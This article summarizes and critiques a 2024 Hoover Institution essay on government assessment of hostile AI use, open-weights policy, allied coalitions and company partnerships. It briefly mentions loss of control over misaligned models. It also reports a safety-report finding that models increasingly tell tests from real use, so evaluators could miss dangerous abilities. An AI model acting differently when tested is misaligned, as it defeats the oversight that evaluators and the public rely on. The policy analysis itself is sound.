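# "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts": Philip Zelikow's 2024 Hoover Essay on AI Threats

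## The authors and the policy setting, 2023 to November 2024

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) is an essay by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny on the threats that hostile states and groups could pose with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The authors argue that governments need their own ability to find out how "the worst people in the world" could use AI at its most powerful, which involves much more than checking whether a company's product is safe. They want the United States to build that ability with allies and private companies, and they accept that civilian AI safety institutes should lead, working with the intelligence and defense agencies.

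The Hoover Institution, a public policy research center at Stanford University, published the essay in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Cuéllar then led, lists it under December 4. The authors leave aside how the American military should use AI, including in autonomous weapons. They take no position on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive or how dangerous it would be, though they treat it as a serious prospect. They define AGI as AI that reaches or begins to exceed the upper limits of human ability across all or most cognitive domains, and that may speed up the development of still stronger AI.

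### Models, weights and tests

The AI models the essay discusses are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer adjusts these numbers during training, as it processes huge quantities of text and other data. The largest version of Llama 3.1, from Facebook's parent company Meta, has 405 billion parameters. A frontier model is one at or near the most advanced level of capability at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. In late 2024 only a handful of companies seemed able to build one, because it takes so much computing power, energy and infrastructure.

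A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets the company monitor for misuse. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weights". Anyone can then download the model, run it privately, remove its safeguards and fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose). The company cannot recall the model after publishing the weights.

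Open weights also made it harder to assume a safe American lead. Zelikow and his colleagues wrote that the best open-weights model in the world might now be Chinese. They pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which had outperformed the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a broad range of benchmarks.

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before its developer releases it. Evaluators run tests, called dangerous capability evaluations, to learn whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the tests turn up something alarming, the developer can still fix the model or hold it back, which is no longer possible once a model has been released with open weights.

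### The four authors

Zelikow is a historian, a lawyer and a former career diplomat. He held a chair in history at the University of Virginia for twenty-five years, worked in five presidential administrations and directed three bipartisan national commissions, including the one that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks. He is a senior fellow at Hoover and, according to Hoover's announcement of the essay, leads its Workshops on Urgent Security Choices. The essay's comparisons with nuclear history, such as the debates among allies between 1942 and 1963 over sharing atomic know-how, are within his field.

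Cuéllar had been a justice of the Supreme Court of California and had served in three presidential administrations. He was president of Carnegie from 2021 to 2026. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and later hired him, he also served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and co-led California's Frontier AI Working Group.

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *Eric Schmidt*. He then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise the government on competing with its adversaries in AI. In 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a written statement to a Senate forum, Schmidt called it a nonpartisan nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness.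 *Playing Both Sides* (2022), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, criticized the project as a "privatized version" of the federal commission, because Schmidt had formed it with the commission's vice chair and executive director, and a Schmidt family fund paid for it.

Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He later led technology and national security policy at the White House, in both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He became president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny*, a profile on the OECD's AI site.

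### Ties to AI companies

Three of the four authors have held a post at, or a stake in, a company that develops AI. Cuéllar was on the board of Inflection AI when the essay came out, as disclosed in the biographical note at the end of the text.

Matheny had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board of directors, a share that was to grow into a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names him among the five initial trustees, who took their seats in 2023. He left that December. Anthropic said he did so to preempt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, in a notice that a commenter quoted under Zach Stein-Perlman's critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

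Schmidt's interests were financial and much wider. Anthropic (2021) listed him among the investors in its $124 million Series A round of May 2021 but did not give the size of his share. In October 2022, CNBC reported, in an article that Slashdot excerpted and Newsio reposted, that Schmidt had made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the federal commission. CNBC saw no indication that he had broken ethics rules or the law, and noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside advisory group of people from industry. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* later reported that at least 57 AI companies had money from Schmidt's venture funds or from funds in which he has a stake.

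In 2019, while Schmidt led the commission and spoke publicly of China's "autocratic agenda," his private foundation made a $17 million investment that is in tension with the essay's warnings about China. In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counts the investment among his links to the Chinese AI industry.

Cuéllar's own connection with Anthropic began thirteen months after publication, with a seat on its Long-Term Benefit Trust that Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21, 2026. He gave up that seat to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. Dastin reported the move for Reuters on August 4, 2026, in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Given this timing, neither post is evidence of a conflict of interest when the essay was written.

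The essay's biographies omit Schmidt's investments and Matheny's months as a trustee. The first omission is more serious because Zelikow and colleagues recommend that governments sign longer-term contracts with frontier companies and take an interest in their profitability, and an investor in those companies stands to gain from both. They also favor a presumption against publishing the weights of frontier models that have not been independently evaluated. This would restrict open-weights developers far more than it would Anthropic, which does not publish its weights.

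Yet some passages would be odd in a lobbying document. The authors write that "companies should not grade their own homework," and they explain how a president could commandeer chips under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Readers have reason to check the passages on money and open weights with some care, but little reason to dismiss the whole essay.

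### How the text came about

The authors trace the essay to a series of meetings. They attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In July 2024 they presented some of the ideas at a conference of the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy program of the Aspen Institute. Carnegie, which Cuéllar ran, and RAND, which Matheny ran, sponsored further meetings on AI and security. Zelikow had also begun to make the case in public. He was the only speaker in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Hoover Institution video of August 15, 2024, about the possibility that Russia, North Korea and Iran would turn AI into a weapon.

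The authors then sent drafts to officials in several governments and to representatives of leading AI companies. They say they "sifted" the suggestions, but they do not name the officials or the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which passages the companies influenced. They do name Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, who read the draft several times. His panel drew on thirty countries, including China, and grew out of the Bletchley process. In a footnote, they thank Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for helping bring the Tencent model to their attention.

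Work on the text continued until shortly before publication. It cites an OpenAI policy paper of November 13, 2024, and refers throughout to an "incoming" Trump administration, so the final version dates from the weeks after the presidential election.

### What governments already had

The Bletchley summit helped launch the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain put its institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The United States followed with one in the Department of Commerce, under the agency for measurement and technical standards. The U.S. institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Zelikow and his colleagues admired how quickly the governments acted and called the institutes "brilliantly improvised."

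The authors reported that the two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding so that the institutes could work together, and that the institutes had begun pre-deployment tests on frontier models from three leading companies. The authors thought both sides were learning from the tests. But the institutes had modest legal powers, and the tests went ahead because the companies allowed them.

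Many other international arrangements were also voluntary. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed to draw up a code of conduct for AI companies. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of national institutes. China did not sign, though it seemed to be planning its own institute. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish their methods for assessing risk and to withhold any model whose risks they considered "intolerable," with each company setting its own threshold.

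The American government had chosen to wait before setting a long-term policy on open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, concluded that the future was too uncertain for a definitive long-term strategy. It advised the government to keep monitoring the field and build the capacity to respond, without restricting open models or committing to openness.

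In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, the step that came closest to the authors' own agenda. Zelikow and colleagues describe it as creating a complex, multi-agency process for evaluating the more serious threats to national security. The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department that was barely a year old, became a kind of hub, able to work with the security agencies on classified matters, including assessments of what adversaries might do. Britain already had a comparable arrangement with its security services, and the authors suspected that it was further along with such evaluations.

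The authors doubted that the institutes had the resources for their mission. Almost all lacked adequate funding, and most of the money, staff and expertise for testing AI remained inside a few companies. Governments did not yet have the technical teams or computing infrastructure to explore what an enemy might build. The United States planned to expand secure computing at two Department of Energy laboratories, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Livermore in California, but the authors could not tell whether broader investment would follow.

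Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, so the reports that the October memorandum required from agencies would fall due under his administration in 2025. Zelikow and his colleagues expected the new government to reaffirm at least the mission of assessing hostile uses of AI, and they thought an intelligence and defense agenda for AI would probably take shape that year. They believed the memorandum had the force of law, but only until the next president chose to rescind it.

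## The case for governments to assess AI threats themselves, December 2024

When the essay came out, the British and American institutes were already testing companies' models before release. Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to also find out what an enemy could do with AI that no company would build. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can predict how AI will develop or what people will use it for, and that includes the people who build it.
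2. Hostile states, and possibly other groups, may train models for their own purposes, with data and methods unlike those of any company in the free world.
3. Companies have little motive to study such models, because the work is unlikely to make money and has nothing to do with their business plans.
4. Companies also lack the secret intelligence that would tell them what to look for.

Therefore, governments need an independent capacity to evaluate the most dangerous risks, including those that come from enemies.

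"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" bases its first premise on the history of technology. The companies that built the first computers expected them to have very limited uses. The paper quotes an essay on technological change by Nathan Rosenberg, who explained that new technologies usually start out primitive and find their eventual uses through long improvement. But uncertainty about a technology's uses would, by itself, justify only monitoring it.

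The argument depends most on its second premise, which also has the least evidence behind it. If enemies could do harm only with the models that companies sell or publish, governments could learn most of what they need by testing those products with the safeguards removed. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" shows that Chinese developers are competent, and it mentions the Chinese army's use of Meta's Llama 3 and altered copies of Llama 2 that criminals trade on the dark web. These examples all involve models much like the companies' own, and the essay gives no example of a hostile model built along lines that no company had tried. Perhaps none existed, or perhaps nobody had looked, since according to the essay governments had not yet seriously evaluated what adversaries could do. The gap in the evidence is a good reason to fund such evaluations, but it doesn't show how large the program should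 be.

### Two threats and two kinds of work

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" distinguishes two threats. The first is that the worst people and governments in the world will use the most advanced possible models for biological attacks, cyberattacks, or strategic surprise, meaning an unexpected capability that changes the balance of power before a defense exists. The second is that people will lose control of a highly capable model that is misaligned, which means it pursues ends its makers did not intend.

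Most of the essay is about hostile use of AI. Explaining the group's view of rogue AI in a 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow said that some scientists consider it a very serious threat, others do not, and "we don't know who's right." He thought governments should evaluate the threat anyway so they could prepare if it proved serious. The essay suggests that they draw up a "playbook of options" for when AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest, which the authors thought could happen in 2025. To use it, officials would need enough access to the most advanced models to judge when to take extraordinary measures to secure them.

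Testing companies' products and anticipating hostile tools are separate tasks, although they overlap. Zelikow said in the interview that a product becomes a national security matter when it could enable something that might kill thousands of people. An adversary's model might have nothing in common with that product. For instance, it might depend on satellite data that no AI company holds.

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" proposes four aims for product testing, including weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, on the assumption that people will misuse it. Steam engines, cars and aircraft killed many people and still became essential, so a list of dangers is not enough to reject a model. Evaluators should also learn how far developers can manage the risks through a model's design and training data, or through hardware features that limit misuse. The hardware idea is still at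 a very early stage.

Another aim is to influence how courts judge liability. Courts deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable precautions often rely on expert analyses and industry standards, even voluntary ones. Guidance from the institutes on good practice could develop into a "safe harbor," a set of precautions that shields a company from liability if it follows them. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" also argues that if the institutes found catastrophic risks well in excess of a model's likely utility, the liability might bankrupt even the biggest companies.

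"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" also tries to define "independent" evaluation when most of the expertise is inside a few companies. The authors do not expect governments to repeat every costly test, so companies can do much of the testing. But the institutes must at least be able to check the companies' work rigorously, reach their own judgments and explain them to the public.

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" leaves it to democratic government, informed by the evaluators, to decide whether a risk is worth taking. If the evaluators decided, a small technical office would in effect choose which AI products the public may have.

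### The base camp

The authors call the capacity they want a "base camp," and AGI the summit above it. At the base camp, governments could evaluate the worst dangers and start work on countermeasures. The authors think it is too soon to judge whether governments should then pursue AGI themselves, pay companies to do so, or follow behind.

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" takes no position on when AGI will arrive, because someone who expects it within two years and someone who thinks it will never come could both want a government able to tell what a hostile model can do. The essay adds that some breakthroughs may come from AI built for one specialized task and may have little to do with AGI or language models.

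Although the authors are neutral about AGI, they do take a position on how soon AI could become dangerous. They call for "massive action" in 2025, and a government that believed dangerous capabilities were decades away could reasonably spend the money elsewhere. Zelikow was more open about this in the interview, saying the group believed that models presenting clear catastrophic risks might appear over the next couple of years.

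### The presumption against releasing frontier weights

For open-weights models, Zelikow and colleagues want the independent evaluation to come before release. Without it, they say, there should be a presumption against publishing the weights of a frontier model. They give six reasons:

1. Rival armed forces use open American models, as the Chinese army does.
2. Developers cannot easily monitor an open model for misuse, so they also learn less about the people misusing it.
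3. Users can easily remove the safeguards after release.
4. Users can fine-tune the model on malicious data.
5. Release is irreversible, even if someone discovers a danger later.
6. Later techniques may draw out abilities that nobody noticed at the time of release. The authors call this "capability overhang" and cite OpenAI's o1, which showed how much improvements after training can add.

Irreversibility is the strongest reason for a presumption, because a mistaken release could do far more harm than a delayed one. Capability overhang is a problem for the essay's own remedy, because an evaluation before release may miss hidden abilities that new techniques can bring out years later. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" calls for more realistic tests, with safeguards removed and models fine-tuned on data that adversaries might use, but that helps only with techniques the evaluators already know.

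This goes further than the Commerce Department's July 2024 advice to monitor open models without restricting them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ruled out restrictions only "at this time" in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) stressed that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

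"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" and the agency both called for a government able to spot risks. The agency would let developers publish the systems then available while officials watched for trouble, whereas the essay favored a presumption that developers of frontier models would hold back releases until an independent evaluation. None of the essay's six reasons concerns the benefits of open models, which is odd given its rule that evaluators must consider usefulness alongside risks. The essay also doesn't say who would enforce the presumption or how long an evaluation could delay a release.

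An American presumption would also do little about Chinese open models such as Tencent's. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" concedes that restrictions can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but cannot prevent it. It argues that if restrictions fail altogether, governments will have an even greater need to assess the threats and develop countermeasures. This part of the argument holds up well because the case for independent capacity does not depend on the presumption.

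### One example, from assessment to countermeasures

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" notes that someone could fine-tune an open model on virology publications to make it a better tutor for creating biological weapons. The essay covers this example in a single sentence, but other passages indicate how a government would handle it.

Evaluators would begin testing the model in a secure facility before its release. They would remove its safeguards, adapt it as an adversary might, and judge how much dangerous help it gave. Intelligence agencies could add information, unavailable to the developer, about groups seeking such help.

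The evaluators would then report to elected leaders and the officials under them, who would weigh the danger against the model's value for uses such as medical research. They might accept the release, ask for stronger safeguards, or prefer that the company offer access only through an API. A binding refusal might need new legislation. Until then, governments would have to rely largely on companies' fear of lawsuits to deter releases they objected to.

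The same specialists would help develop countermeasures, since the people who study a threat usually know best what a defense requires. They could advise on biological defenses, which the authors consider poor in the United States even after COVID-19, and give intelligence agencies a list of warning signs. If a foreign developer had already published the model, it would be too late to decide about release, and countermeasures would be the only option.

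### Building dangerous models in order to defend against them

The hardest proposal to accept is that evaluators build up dangerous capabilities themselves, as well as test other people's models. The authors expect much of the allied work to require models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm." Evaluators would also use capability elicitation, which means testing that tries to bring out the most a model can do, including what its maker did not intend. The authors call such work a "morally challenging necessity." They think it may be the best way to counter the harm and to learn the signs that somebody else is building such a model.

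"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" draws the justification for this work from vaccine research. Vaccine designers work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in costly laboratories at Biosafety Levels 3 and 4, the two strictest. Zelikow put the analogy more strongly in the interview, saying that scientists "have to develop the virus in order to develop a vaccine for it." The essay's wording is more accurate, because vaccine work usually starts from a pathogen that already exists. A model trained to do what an enemy might someday do is closer to a pathogen that scientists invent for the purpose.

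Biologists have long debated that kind of research. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Jonathan Tucker argued against it in 2004, when the Bush administration was expanding laboratory studies of weapons that terrorists might develop. Tucker was writing about germs, not AI, but his objections are a useful test of the analogy.

He feared leaks most of all, and he expected them to come from trusted insiders, who could carry a culture out of the building in a small plastic vial. AI models are easier to protect in one respect. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect model weights from theft, noted that a frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. But a successful thief would avoid the cost of training, which one estimate cited by RAND put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and could run the stolen copy for a fraction of a cent per word.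 RAND also pointed out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. An engineer could presumably also memorize a method of making a model dangerous.

Tucker also worried greatly about secrecy, because rivals judge a program by what it can do and may not believe assurances about its purpose. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefense projects, one of which reconstructed a Soviet-designed biological bomblet. The United States had not listed them in its annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Tucker wrote that if Iran had done the same, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. He warned that rivals would respond to such work with their own programs. Zelikow and colleagues do not discuss how China might react to a secret allied program for building harmful models, and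 Zelikow would keep China out of the inner group.

Tucker recommended joint research with allies, which the essay's proposed coalition would provide. He also wanted governments to declare every project, including secret ones, while leaving out sensitive technical details, but the essay proposes nothing similar.

Tucker's objection about "mirror-imaging" may be the most damaging. Analysts tend to assume that an adversary will approach a technical problem the way they would, so the weapons they invent may be the wrong ones to prepare for. The more an enemy's AI models differ from Western ones, the more governments need to study them, but the less likely evaluators are to guess correctly what they look like. Tucker's claim that the adversaries of 2004 lacked advanced technology does not carry over to AI, however, since "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" focuses on threats from states with leading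 AI developers.

Tucker quoted Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran a biological threat program at the Department of Homeland Security, as saying that his staff would not make organisms more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might have to recreate a threat if validated information indicated that someone else had made it. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" could have proposed a similar limit on AI work. This would reduce both the guesswork and the danger, but it would also leave governments less able to anticipate surprises, which was the reason for the program.

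American policy on biology has since become stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance the properties of a biological agent. The policy rests on the judgment that the risks of some research outweigh its potential benefits and that nobody should do it anywhere. It does not cover AI, but "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" draws its analogy from biology. The essay names no AI experiment that would be too dangerous even in a secure facility.

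"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" proposes regulating the evaluation work itself, as governments already regulate work on extreme biohazards, and conducting it under very high security. RAND's study sets out five security levels. At Security Level 5, a facility should be able to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The essay says evaluators will probably need that level, and it cites a draft by RAND researchers who doubted that anyone could reach it without significant government help. Such facilities take years to plan and build, which fits poorly with a program that must start "immediately." The RAND study also deals only with the theft and copying of weights. Its security measures would not stop a dangerous model from escaping its operators' control or reassure a suspicious rival.

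### Objections from opposite sides

Some critics of AI policy fear that preparing for danger will stifle innovation. Jonathan Movroydis, who interviewed Zelikow for Hoover, cited two. The investor Marc Andreessen had protested against the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology should be restricted until someone shows it is safe. John Cochrane, a Hoover fellow, had warned against preemptive regulation of AI. Movroydis presented both as objecting to a general approach to AI, not to this essay.

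Zelikow replied that his group shared the concern. It had not called for bans on research, which would probably be futile. But he said that a government that does not ban research had better be able to evaluate the risks and develop countermeasures. He compared AI with nuclear fission. The United States did not try to forbid work on fission, so its government had to be at the frontier of the research, including weapons research.

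Zelikow's reply works for the core of the proposal, since a government team that studies hostile AI takes nothing away from a start-up. It works less well for open weights, because a presumption against release is a precaution of just the kind Andreessen dislikes, even if no law enforces it. The reply leaves out this point, as well as the authors' statement that better-informed governments may later choose to limit who can create more advanced AI or to oversee the training of new models.

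From the other side, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race weakens safety standards. The two AI Now Institute researchers say AI companies and safety organizations have used the race with China to justify deploying unreliable systems. They expect lax rules for military AI to spread to areas such as policing and energy, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other. They too address the general approach rather than the Hoover essay, which they don't cite, though they do cite a *Time* article that Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks. Much of their paper concerns AI in combat, which Zelikow and colleagues set aside.

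Still, part of the criticism applies. Khlaaf and Myers West consider tests of a model's general capabilities a weak substitute for proof that a system is safe in a particular use, and they name Britain's institute among the bodies relying on such tests. They want society to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. Their example is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr also held that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" has almost the same rule about evaluators and elected government, but doesn't specify how much risk would be too much or how a government should set the limit.

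Secrecy makes that omission more serious. The authors want evaluators to explain their judgments in terms that mean something to "anxious citizens and their representatives." The institutes could publish their findings on commercial products, but the most important evidence about hostile models would be classified, and voters would have to trust officials who had seen it.

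## The proposed alliance and partnership with companies, December 2024

Assessing hostile AI would be secret, dangerous and expensive work, and Zelikow and his colleagues did not want the United States to attempt it alone. The companies, researchers and suppliers behind frontier AI come from many countries. The authors proposed three circles of cooperation that would grow out of the agreement between the American and British institutes, with larger circles doing less sensitive work.

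| Circle | Members | Task | What members share | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI defense | The United States and Britain, then other chosen allies | Assess hostile uses of AI and develop countermeasures | Secret findings, expertise, energy and capital | Excluded |
| Producers and suppliers | Countries that make advanced AI or its hardware, and the wider group of safety institutes | Promote safe development and use | Guidance, testing methods and standards, perhaps also the benefits of AI | Welcome if it sets up a safety institute |
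| Wider international community | Governments and scientists generally | Agree on what the science shows | Published research | Already taking part |

### The inner circle

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" uses the term "coalition defense" for the work of the smallest circle. Its authors wanted to keep and expand the British-American partnership, but they named no further members. They thought the hardest choice of 2025 might be whether and how to approach other allies.

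The authors advised against choosing Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as the inner circle by reflex, because it dates mainly from the Second World War and arose from the needs of intercepting communications. They named six economies that dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Only the United States belongs to Five Eyes. Making chips would not by itself qualify a country for the inner circle, but the list shows that the old alliance is a poor fit for AI. The authors thought the coalition could still learn from Five Eyes how countries build trust and cooperate on counterintelligence.

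"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" also reviews the arguments over sharing nuclear know-how between 1942 and 1963. The Americans and British began as close partners, fell out and later reconciled. Eisenhower's administration moved toward sharing more with allies, but Kennedy's retreated from this. An AI coalition could break down in the same way after an election, yet the essay doesn't discuss what would happen to shared secrets if a member left.

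### China and the suppliers' group

Some people wanted to keep China out of the network of safety institutes because some of the research was sensitive. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" proposed moving that research into the inner circle so that China could attend the wider meetings. In his Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow said the Chinese shared many general safety concerns and could discuss a suppliers' group, but could not join a group dealing with the most dangerous capabilities.

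The suppliers' group would use choke points in the hardware supply chain. Its model is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully if they gave up military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, provided the help and the monitoring. In the AI version, credited to Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 article "Chips for Peace," the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that agreed to regulate AI at home. Export controls on key hardware might enforce the deal. In a variation suggested by Colin Kahl, companies would share the benefits in return for the government support they need to pursue AGI.

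The authors thought both ideas worth considering but endorsed neither, since governments had not yet settled their own relations with the companies. They also left open what China would gain. The United States was already using export controls to hold back its AI competitors, so China would be joining a group whose main leverage was hardware Washington did not want China to have.

### What nuclear history can and cannot teach

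Zelikow and colleagues borrowed from Atoms for Peace but thought arms control was a poor model for AI. They found the record of the nuclear nonproliferation agreements mixed and that of the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging. Companies control AI technology, and governments had not yet seriously studied how an enemy might use it. They thought a treaty dividing the world into "haves" and "have nots" would be premature when the "haves" had not worked out their own principles.

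"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" also argues that arms control would be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. That count starts in 1945. Counting from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 gives fourteen years, which would still be far too long for AI. The paper adds that past agreements worked when each side understood the other's strategic needs and both knew what inspectors could verify. On that view, threat assessment has to come before any treaty, because governments cannot negotiate limits on dangers they have not identified.

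Nuclear comparisons have since become even more common, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that they are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons finds the analogy helpful as a warning against giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might later help others harm millions. But Gibbons also quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose capability.

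"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" does not take the nuclear analogy as far as proposing a Manhattan Project, and Zelikow called private control of the technology an "absolutely critical" difference from the nuclear case. But public release weakens the Atoms for Peace idea, because countries that can download a strong open-weights model get many of the benefits without agreeing to any safeguards. The suppliers would have only chips, cloud computing and closed models left to bargain with.

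### The scientific report

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" cites the Pugwash Conferences as the precedent for the widest circle. They began bringing scientists together in 1957, at the height of the Cold War, and later influenced high-level politics. The authors thought the most constructive recent development was the panel behind the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. That panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes research for governments.

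China and others wanted to move the AI panel into the United Nations. The authors feared this would bring political pressure and delay. They preferred either a partnership with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose results would feed into the UN, or a secretariat within the network of safety institutes. China belonged to neither body, so either option would need a way to keep it involved.

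The outcome was close to the second option. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, now called the *International AI Safety Report*, with a secretariat shared by Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute. The report's writers narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN's separate scientific panel. The report's list of countries and organizations that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, although the authors had worried about keeping China involved.

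The new edition also shows how open science can help the secret work. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities. This would affect the inner circle's tests as much as anyone's. The report makes no policy recommendations and leaves the response to governments.

### Why civilians would lead

Officials in Washington and London preferred to keep the civilian safety institutes in charge even as the defense mission became clearer, and Zelikow and his colleagues were "reluctant to second-guess these choices." They noted that the institutes had to consider more than defense, and that a civilian lead could help sustain political support across the coalition. They were also concerned that American arms export regulations, known as ITAR, were "bound to obstruct" work among several countries.

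The authors warned outsiders to expect strains between the institutes and the security agencies. The institutes would need secret intelligence from agencies that have their own duties to evaluate and respond to threats, and those agencies' habits of secrecy would clash with a project that depends on foreign partners. The authors proposed no procedure for settling disputes.

They also wanted to separate the assessing body from the regulators. Regulation is a national responsibility, and a coalition body would have to deal with regulators in several countries. It would also see companies' trade secrets and have to protect them from competitors. It could give regulators "relevant information" but would stay at arm's length from them. Zelikow also worried in the interview that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation might eliminate skills needed for national security, and a body that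 did not regulate would be easier to defend politically.

### What the companies would give and get

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" argued that public institutions had no prospect of matching the companies' capital, workforce and knowledge. Governments could invest in national laboratories and universities, but companies would have to do most of the work. Zelikow cited as precedents the partnerships that built the American oil, telecommunications and aerospace industries. He wanted the government to draw on private computing power, skills and capital without relying mainly on taxes and government hiring.

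The security work would burden the companies by competing with their own projects for scarce staff and computing time. A separate subsidiary for it would be costly and could complicate management. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" therefore advised against relying too much on nationalization or "blunt coercion" and wanted companies to prosper if they performed well. It listed ten issues for the government and the companies to settle, starting with the government's legal powers.

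Under the proposed partnership, companies would get longer contracts that depend less on the annual budget cycle, to justify heavy investment. In return, they might have to serve customers on fair terms, somewhat as railroads did as "common carriers." Limits on mergers or on expansion into related businesses could stop them from using government support to crush rivals. Governments might also have to judge whether open or closed models would better serve their defense needs, since whichever kind loses commercially could run out of investors.

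Three more are infrastructure: hardware, land and electricity. Environmental reviews and other permits can delay American construction by years. OpenAI had proposed special economic zones to speed up approvals, but "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" said this proposal understated the difficulties. It suggested fast approval for a few projects tied to allied defense, some of which could be abroad. Data centers used only a small share of the world's power, but they were straining particular regions, with demand growing by more than 10,000 gigawatt-hours over five years in Virginia and Texas. The essay took a similar approach to electricity, suggesting that a law giving priority to power lines for urgent defense work might pass more easily than a general reform.

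The companies would need immigration rules and security restrictions that let them employ foreign talent. Those employees would also have to believe that their work made many countries safer, not just one. Governments could offer access to some of their data and clarify how copyright applies to training AI models.

The last two issues are security standards and the physical defense of data centers. Governments know how to vet staff and investigate spies, and companies might need their help. Data centers are easy targets, and they become more tempting as they become part of a country's power.

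### What the Defense Production Act allows

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* based the partnership on Title III of the Defense Production Act. It cited a section on moving emerging technologies from commercial research into defense, and wrongly said that the section gave the president "coercive powers" to make firms participate. The section says the president "may make provision" for purchases and similar support, and elsewhere the U.S. Code describes the Title III authority as a way to provide "appropriate incentives." *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies as the support available under Title III.

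The power to compel companies is in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" cites correctly when it discusses chips. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for materials and services and put them ahead of other work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title I might therefore cover testing services as well as chips, but under stricter conditions than the essay's account of Title III suggests. The essay's word "commandeer" is also too strong, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

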